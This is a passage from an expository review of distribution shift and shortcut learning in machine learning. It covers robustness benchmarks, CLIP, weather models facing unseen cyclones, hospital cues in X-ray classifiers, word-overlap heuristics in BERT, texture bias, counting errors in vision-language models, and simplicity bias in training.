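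Networks trained on images from the web have already encountered distortions like the noise and blur in ImageNet-C. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similar distortions in LAION, a huge public collection of web images. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that the model has seen such images before. They designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding an image as a mosaic of other images or covering it with stickers.

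One large network, trained on LAION and then on ImageNet, sorted 99.8 per cent of the undistorted images correctly into 16 broad classes. Its accuracy averaged 57 per cent over the six distortions and was 24.6 per cent for stickers. Further training on images with the same distortions raised the average to 88 per cent. The distorted images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the network had not previously learned to use it. Li, Klein and colleagues warn that the retrained network probably relied on cues that people do not use.

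In a comparison of 58 vision models with 19 people, the best model matched or beat the best person on most image distortions. People still did better on the strongest version of one distortion, which cuts the picture into bent vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on such tests. The models and the people tended to fail on different images, so equal accuracy does not imply that they use the same features.

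### Accuracy on the line

WILDS is a collection of data sets in which the shift comes from real applications. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used three of these data sets, along with variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old data.

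The points usually lay close to a straight line, especially after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is again the share of the bell curve below $z$. The last column shows how closely the points follow the line, with 1 for a perfect fit:

| Old data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
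| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras; networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras; models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random noise | not given | 0.44 |
| Tissue samples | Samples from a new hospital | not given | no clear line |

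On the data sets with a close fit, changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images moved the model along the line but not off it. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not predict this pattern, because it can guarantee that the new accuracy is predictable only when the new and old accuracies are nearly equal. Here the two accuracies clearly differed, but the new one was still predictable from the old.

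Miller and colleagues derived such a line in a simple case. Two classes form clouds around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with noise of size $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ of length 1 has an accuracy of $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. The shift moves the centre to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and changes the noise to $\gamma\sigma$. In many dimensions, $\theta$ is almost at right angles to $\Delta$, so that term nearly vanishes, leaving

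$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier's accuracy falls from 90 per cent to about 82 per cent, or from 97.7 per cent to about 92 per cent. In this model, the shift determines the slope of the line, and where a classifier falls on that line depends on its ordinary accuracy. The derivation fails if someone who knows the classifiers chooses $\Delta$, as an attacker would.

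The linear relation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data also fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds of data points. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas random noise varies equally in all of them. When Miller and colleagues replaced such noise with noise that varied in the same way as CIFAR-10 images, the $R^2$ of the linear fit rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

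The tissue samples are the most important exception. Networks that correctly classified about 95 per cent of samples from the old hospitals scored anywhere from 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent at the new one. Since the shift was the same for every network, it cannot alone explain why only some failed. This is a case of underspecification, in which models with equally good test results behave differently in use.

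*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that higher accuracy on the old data can even go with lower accuracy on the new when models memorise wrong labels and the data contain many irrelevant features. More training data can make this worse. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to tabular data and warns that training on uncurated text representations can produce spurious predictions of performance when the data change.

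*CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger networks lost less accuracy as the conditions in an image gradually changed. The number of parameters had no further effect once the analysis accounted for the larger networks' higher accuracy on ordinary images.

### Effective robustness and CLIP

Because better models usually do better on new data anyway, a fair test has to compare models with the same ordinary accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined a model's effective robustness as

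$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ gives the new accuracy that one would expect from the trend for standard models. They tested 204 models and found few that clearly rose above the trend. The measure can mislead by itself, because a change that ruins ordinary accuracy may also bring a model above the line. They therefore asked for a second gain, in accuracy on the new data itself.

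In 2021, CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, became the first to score far above the line. It learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. Typical ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP models lost about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues investigated why in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

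To test the effect of language, researchers found the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match these photographs with their captions and another to predict the usual class labels. Both networks showed the same relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on changed data, so captions alone did not make the network more robust.

They then used about 15 million varied photographs from the website Flickr. One network learned mostly from the images alone and used captions only to look for class names. It scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the shifted test sets. A network trained with CLIP's method on the same photographs scored 37.9 and 19.9 per cent, and the two had similar effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that using fewer images from the same source does not change effective robustness, and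 Fang and colleagues found that CLIP's type of loss and the wording of its class descriptions had little effect. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from more varied training images.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause as an open question. Even if the answer is variety, it could help in two ways. A network might learn more general features from varied data, or the data might include pictures like those in the new test sets, which would make the shift smaller for CLIP than for an ImageNet model. The web images that resemble ImageNet-C show that the second effect is real, but not how much of the gain it explains.

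Further training can remove the advantage. The table shows accuracies in per cent from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026). The last column shows effective robustness, measured against Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | Art and other renditions | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.4 | 0.0 | 61.9 | 48.3 | 77.6 | +6.2 |
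| CLIP, further trained on ImageNet | 81.3 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 45.1 | 65.6 | +0.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 51.6 | 75.1 | +1.7 |
| TeCoA | 66.8 | 31.2 | 52.3 | 32.1 | 57.2 | −1.6 |

Training CLIP further on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ImageNet photographs but lowered it on sketches and art. WiSE-FT, which averages the parameters from before and after this training, avoided most of that loss. TeCoA, which trains CLIP on adversarial examples, produced the only model with any resistance to attack, but that model did worst on every shifted test set. Robustness to natural shifts is therefore a different property from robustness to small deliberate changes.

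Distribution shift is harder to define for language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a test's prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges as parts of its distribution, so performance can fall when any of them changes.

### From random noise to small perturbations

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connected one kind of shift with adversarial examples. Suppose the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at a Euclidean distance $d$ from an image. Add random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every pixel. In the direction of the boundary, the noise also has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, however many pixels there are, so it crosses the boundary with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$. If the network gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy images wrong, then

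$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1 per cent, $d = 0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$. The noise has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 numbers. For the ImageNet photograph, a 1 per cent error rate under this noise therefore implies that there is an error about 170 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is.

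The formula worked well for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, although real boundaries are not exactly flat. In one ImageNet example, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ produced a particular wrong label 0.1 per cent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest input with that label is 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were further away than predicted.

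On this account, a network that still makes mistakes under random noise cannot easily avoid having adversarial examples. The calculation does not explain why the network makes those mistakes, and the results for TeCoA show that the connection does not hold for every distribution shift.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found a sharper difference between ordinary test errors and adversarial errors, using an artificial visual task in which the correct boundary between classes was known. With almost unlimited training data, test errors lay near that boundary, where people also found the images difficult, but adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere. When attacks were restricted to producing valid images for the task, adversarial errors fell by 90 per cent. Most of the attacks had therefore worked by moving images outside the range of the training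 data. Training with random noise, which widens that range, had a similar effect.

### Forecasting cyclones absent from the training data

Most studies of shift compare data sets that differ in many unknown ways. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created the shift themselves. They trained FourCastNet, a global weather forecasting network, on records from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded almost all cyclones of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison they trained another version with the same number of other samples removed.

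The test storms were 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. Forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones barely went below 980 hPa. If a forecast started when the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. All versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather, so the usual scores did not reveal this failure. Importance weighting could not have helped, because the training data contained no strong cyclones to weight.

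The networks had the same design and objective, so in this case the gap in the training data caused the failure. The training data still contained equally low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, but these did not help, probably because they work by different physical processes. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the networks could still forecast some intense storms there, apparently by learning from similar ones elsewhere.

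Something similar may have happened with the record rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines. Two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest rainfall for the region in their training data. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) attributes this to similar events from other regions in the models' global training data.

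Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that other reports of AI models failing on record-breaking weather partly reflect the training objective. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out peaks. If researchers then examine only the events that turned out to be extreme, even a perfect average will look too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI systems that instead produce a range of forecasts, using local records broken in 2022. These systems beat the leading physics-based system for heat and cold at almost every forecast length. As events went further beyond the record, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found the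 same advantage for heat in every region they examined.

The training objective cannot explain the result of the cyclone experiment, because it was the same for every version of FourCastNet. Local heat records are also an easier test, because the training data may include hotter days elsewhere. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) comes closer to Sun and colleagues' design. It excluded the 96 most extreme storm records, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data of a model called StormGen. When explicitly instructed to produce an extreme storm, the model still generated storms as long and intense as many of those excluded. This shows some ability to extrapolate, but it doesn't show that the model would have forecast such a storm without that instruction.

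Cyclone strength remained a weakness even for newer systems whose training data included strong storms. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that one of them, FGN, predicted the position of about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physics-based system, but still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that also learned from a dedicated cyclone database and predicted intensity better than specialised regional models, even though its input data were far coarser. Better data on storms therefore seem to have mattered more than finer resolution.

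## Evidence that networks learn shortcuts

When a network loses accuracy on new data, it must have relied on something that changed, but the drop in accuracy does not show what. Before 2020, researchers had found many networks that relied on the wrong features and had described these cases under different names. Geirhos and colleagues argued that they were all examples of one problem, which they called shortcut learning.

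Two of the older names for shortcut learning come from stories. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements its questioners made without noticing. The other story is a legend, with no reliable record of the experiment, about a network that supposedly learned to find tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. In *Shortcuts*, an article for general readers in The Gradient, Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis describe a real case from a laboratory in Oxford. Rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats see colour poorly. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell.

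### Four kinds of decision rule

By Geirhos and colleagues' definition, a shortcut passes the usual test but fails when conditions change. They compare it with other decision rules in a toy problem, in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The possible rules form a ladder:

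| Kind of rule | Example | Training pictures | Ordinary test | Changed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a solution | Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting | Memorise each training picture | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | Go by position, or count white pixels (moons are smaller) | works | works | fails |
| Intended solution | Go by shape | works | works | works |

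A simple network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture, and it did no better than guessing when they could appear anywhere. Both shape and position gave the right answer in training, so the training pictures didn't show which one the designers wanted the network to use. The shortcut also depended on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, could not have taken it.

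The last two rows differ only in people's intentions, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. If the task were to sort pictures by layout, shape would be the shortcut. The definition also includes failure under changed conditions, so saying that a network failed because it had learned a shortcut explains little. To explain the failure, researchers have to identify the cue independently of the failure and show that changing the cue changes the network's answers. They have done this more fully for some of the best-known cases than for others.

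### Animals in new places

Beery and colleagues, who reported the cow on the beach, ran their main experiment on 57,868 photographs from camera traps at 20 places in the American Southwest. A camera trap stays in one spot and takes pictures when it detects heat or movement, so its background hardly changes. They trained a network on photographs taken at ten of the places on even-numbered days. They tested it on photographs from the same places on odd-numbered days, and on photographs from nine other places.

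The error rate was 19.06 per cent at the familiar places and 41.04 per cent at the new ones. When Beery and colleagues cropped every photograph to the animal before training and testing, the error rates fell to 8.14 and 19.56 per cent. Removing most of the background therefore roughly halved the gap, from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new places.

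The background seems to have been part of the problem, but the experiment does not establish what else was. Cropped pictures still contain some background, and some cameras used infrared light while others used a white flash. Each place also had its own mix of species, so a network that recognised the place could have used it to guess the animal. Beery and colleagues doubted that the mix of species explained the loss of accuracy, because the familiar and new places had similar mixes overall, but that does not rule out a separate cue at each place. *WildIng* (2026) combines these photographs with pictures from the Serengeti to test models across continents.

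### X-rays and where they came from

In the pneumonia case, Zech and colleagues suspected that the hospital was the cue, so they tested this by varying how much it revealed about whether a patient had pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In every group, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each group and scored it as before, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

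| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Score, same two hospitals | Score, third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, knowing the hospital did not help predict the disease, and the network did about equally well at all three hospitals. The more the hospital helped predict the disease, the better the network scored on X-rays from the two familiar hospitals and the worse it scored at the third. The scores at the third hospital are again imprecise, but those for the familiar hospitals are not. Since the groups differed only in how the cases were divided, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

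Developers could not easily have removed the cues that identified the hospital. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of each X-ray to mark the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between hospitals. Removing the token would not have been enough. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Training on one hospital alone would not have solved the problem either, because a network could still have used the department as a cue. At Mount Sinai, another network distinguished ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays without error, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1 per cent in the wards and 32.8 per cent in the emergency department.

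During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers built training sets in which this kind of cue was nearly perfect. They took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combining 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler networks lost as much, and so did networks trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the first collection.

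DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers for left and right between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another negative X-ray, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in the positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These edits involved very few images, but they show directly that irrelevant details could change the networks' answers.

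Testing a network at a new hospital does not reveal every shortcut. For example, patients' positions differed in both of DeGrave and colleagues' collections, so a network that relied on this difference could still do well on the outside data. They inferred that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shared cues. Zech and colleagues describe a similar danger with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients.

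### Word overlap in place of meaning

Language models can also learn shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences and classifies whether the second follows from the first. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model can get this right without understanding either sentence, by answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second.

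McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, found that in MNLI, a standard training set, this rule gave the right answer for 2,158 of the 2,419 sentence pairs it applied to, or 89 per cent. About half of the 261 exceptions had a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with another simple rule about negation and never learn that word order matters.

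To test whether models had learned the rule, McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 new sentence pairs, called HANS. The first sentence always contained all the words of the second, but the second followed from the first in only half of the pairs. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time. All four did well on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, they were almost always right when the second sentence followed from the first. When it didn't, they were right less than 10 per cent of the time in most cases, although guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

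BERT was wrong on every pair in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet in other researchers' tests, BERT had been good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. It therefore seems to have had the information it needed but not used it for this task. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the problem, which also suggests that the training data were largely responsible. Model design made some difference too, since a model given each sentence's grammatical structure did better on some of the pairs.

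Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar result for BERT on a set of written arguments. The word "not" was enough to pick the right line of argument more often than chance, and BERT's performance fell to chance when researchers removed such cues. BERT is small by current standards, and these scores don't indicate how well the language models of 2026 handle the same sentences.

### Texture bias and its revision

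Researchers have also studied which properties of the object itself networks use. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly went by shape and called it a cat, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by texture and called it an elephant. Many researchers concluded that such networks are inherently biased towards texture.

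*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes several problems with this test. The added texture also carried colours and pieces of outline from the second object. It covered the background as well as the object, so the picture contained more evidence for the texture's class. Human participants answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

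A more basic problem is that a forced choice between two cues shows which one a network prefers, but not how much it depends on either. Suppose that a cat's shape gives a network 4 points of evidence for "cat", its texture gives 5, and 3 points are enough for a correct answer. If an elephant's texture gives 5 points for "elephant", the network will label a cat's shape with an elephant's texture as an elephant. But if the texture is removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the network will still answer correctly, because the shape alone gives 4 points.

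Burgert and colleagues therefore measured dependence by weakening one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 classes. They smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture and removed colour by turning the pictures grey. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. A grid of three by three squares breaks up the overall outline, while a grid of six by six also breaks up smaller parts. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

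| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28 per cent when shuffling disrupted local shape, meaning the outlines of parts such as an ear or a wheel. Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

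Comparing the columns for one network is risky, however, because the cues were not weakened equally. Burgert and colleagues found that this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the ResNet's 80 per cent may come from the remaining texture. Comparing people and networks within a column is fairer because they saw the same pictures. Even so, shuffling creates artificial edges that may themselves confuse a network. Modern training often includes similar distortions, which may explain part of the improvement from 28 to 62 per cent.

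The large difference between two versions of the same network counts against an inherent bias. The training data also affect which features a network uses. When Burgert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, it depended more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images, where the surface of a field or forest often defines its class. The claim about texture therefore needed revising, but the older networks still recognised objects differently from people.

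### Counting what is usually there

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have learned what objects normally look like. A model asked how many legs a chicken has in a picture can therefore answer "two" without counting. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pictures in which a familiar thing had an unfamiliar detail, such as a three-legged bird, an Adidas logo with four stripes or a chessboard with an extra row. Two later studies used tighter controls and newer models. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs of pictures that differed only in the number of some part, and most of the numbers were small so that counting would be easy. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 452 real photographs, each edited to remove one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, and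 asked whether that part was visible.

| Study | Models | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, altered images | People, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | 100% | 17.05% | about 45–96% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and 14 open-weight models | 91.6% | 49.5% | 97.5% |
| Luo and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and six others | 94–100% | 40–70% | 97.6% |

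The rows show that the weakness had not disappeared by October 2026, though they do not measure progress over time because the pictures and questions differ. Of the nine models that Luo and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best at 70.1 per cent and Qwen3.8 Omni Flash came second at 60.4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2 per cent, and five models scored below 50, including GPT-6.1 Sol at 46.9. All nine missed the same 73 absent parts. Luo and colleagues did not test the most capable models available at the time, which may do better. The human score in the last row is somewhat inflated, because they kept only photographs that most of their annotators had judged correctly.

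The models Vo and colleagues tested were worst at counting the legs of animals with an extra leg, answering correctly only 2.12 per cent of the time. Across all the altered pictures, 75.7 per cent of their answers matched the usual fact about the object. In the test by Alzahrani and colleagues, 77 per cent of the errors were the usual number. The models chose from four options, so random errors would have been the usual number at most about a third of the time. An inability to count therefore cannot explain most of the errors, although accuracy fell from 69 per cent for two parts to 20 per cent for seven or more.

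The models seem to recognise the object and then give its usual number of parts instead of counting. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name did not prompt the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, removing the background raised accuracy from 17 to 38 per cent. The models missed removed parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when a part was added.

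Warnings help only a little. Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images might be altered and that they should count only what they saw, which raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Switching on step-by-step reasoning, which was off in the main test, added 3.8 points for four models. When Luo and colleagues told their models that an object detector had not found the part, 44 to 85 per cent of the original errors remained, depending on the model.

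Some of these models may contain the right information without using it, much as BERT did. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of a model's image encoder, and it classified 95 per cent of the leg-counting pictures correctly. Luo and colleagues found a smaller gap between the information inside Qwen3-VL-8B and the model's answers. They warn, however, that their classifier may have detected traces of the editing rather than the missing part, and the same could be true of the leg-counting result.

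Answering with the usual number is a shortcut because it works for nearly every real photograph but fails when the object is unusual. Unlike the hospital cue, it relies on knowledge that is true and often useful, for instance when something hides one of a dog's legs. Developers could remove hospital markers from their data without losing anything, but they would not want a model to forget how many legs a dog has. The model errs by using that knowledge even when the picture plainly contradicts it.

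### Looking for cues that nobody suspected

Most of these experiments began with a researcher's guess about the cue. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for cues in models, such as CLIP, that rank images by how well they match a phrase. The program captions every image in a collection and lists what the captions mention. It then checks which of the listed items are more or less common among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection. When AIMv2 ranked images for the word "person", smiling faces were 12 percentage points more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection. The researchers could check 15 associations in a second collection of faces, and 14 of them had the same direction.

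An association of this kind is only a possible shortcut until someone shows that it causes errors. The method also depends on the captions, so it would probably miss a small metal token in the corner of an X-ray.

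## Why training favours shortcuts

A model can learn to depend on a less reliable feature even when another feature in the training set always gives the right label. A small logistic regression example shows how this starts and why it is hard to explain.

Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two features. The core feature equals $y$. The spurious feature equals $5y$ in 90 per cent of cases and $-5y$ in the rest, which are the exceptions. The model's score is a weighted sum of the two. An example's margin $m$ is its score times its label, and its loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Each example pushes a weight in proportion to $1/(1+e^{m})$, which is 0.5 when all weights are zero. The average first pushes are therefore

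$$\text{core: } 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5, \qquad \text{spurious: } 0.5 \times (0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 5) = 2.0 .$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.05 and 0.2. An ordinary example then has a margin of 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, and an exception has a margin of 0.05 − 1 = −0.95. The model gets every exception wrong, even though one of its features predicts the label perfectly.

Further training corrects this. The ordinary examples push less as their margins grow, while the exceptions keep pushing towards the core feature. After about 100 steps, the model classifies everything correctly. In the limit, training approaches the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest pair of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

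$$w_c + 5w_s \ge 1 \quad\text{and}\quad w_c - 5w_s \ge 1 .$$

Adding the two conditions gives $w_c \ge 1$, so the smallest solution is $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. The spurious feature therefore has no weight in the limit, however rare the exceptions are.

Strong early gradients therefore cannot fully explain why models rely on shortcuts. If the training data contain exceptions to a shortcut, the model will keep relying on it only if training stops too soon or there is an easier way to fit the exceptions, such as memorising them.

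### Simple features and starved gradients

If the shortcut has no exceptions in the training data, nothing corrects the early preference for it. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues studied this case with artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). In one data set, each example had 50 coordinates, and each coordinate predicted the label perfectly by itself. A single cut along the first coordinate separated the classes. Along each of the others, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts.

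The trained networks used only the first coordinate. Shuffling it among the examples lowered their accuracy to chance, but shuffling the other 49 made no difference. When the first coordinate was missing, the networks learned to use the banded ones and reached 100 per cent accuracy. Shah and colleagues found the same with pictures that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them scored 95.4 per cent when trained on the vehicles alone.

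Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on simple predictive features before complex ones. It can reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which a simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95 per cent of the time, while more complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still did not use the complex features, and they scored about 95 per cent on new data. Their training accuracy was 98 to nearly 100 per cent, so they had apparently memorised many of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong.

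Gradient starvation is one explanation of why learning stops at the first feature. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory. Once a simple feature classifies an example confidently, that example contributes little to learning other features. At a margin of 5, its gradient is scaled by 0.007, compared with 0.5 at a margin of zero, so its contribution is about 75 times smaller. The 2020 paper compares this to learning chess from a book in which a red arrow marks every best move, so the learner can find the right moves without understanding the game.

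The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large output scores instead of large weights, which keeps the examples contributing to training. In one test, networks had to tell coloured digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80 or 90 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7 per cent with ordinary training and 68.4 per cent with spectral decoupling, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling had still learned the colour cue, but it had also learned the shapes.

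However, this test does not isolate gradient starvation. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and ordinary training may have found the better predictor. The researchers also tuned the methods on the test condition.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a similar result without approximating the network as linear. The label depends on whether two binary inputs differ (the XOR rule), so neither input alone predicts it. A third input matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. They trained a network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step. The network learns the third input first, and the large margins this produces then suppress learning of the XOR rule. After enough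 steps to learn the XOR rule without the third input, the network is right on almost all examples where the third input matches the label and wrong on almost all the others.

The proof requires exceptions to become ever rarer as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learned the XOR rule, while other units kept the shortcut. In a simplified calculation for one unit, the response to the XOR rule grows at a rate of

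$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 0.40 when 10 per cent of the examples are exceptions but only 0.09 when 1 per cent are. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that the spurious feature is the faster one to learn early in training, but for a linearised network.

### Slow correction

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why models fail even when the core feature is simple and predicts the label perfectly. One of their answers is that training corrects its early reliance on the shortcut very slowly. They call this a statistical skew because it depends on how many examples follow the shortcut.

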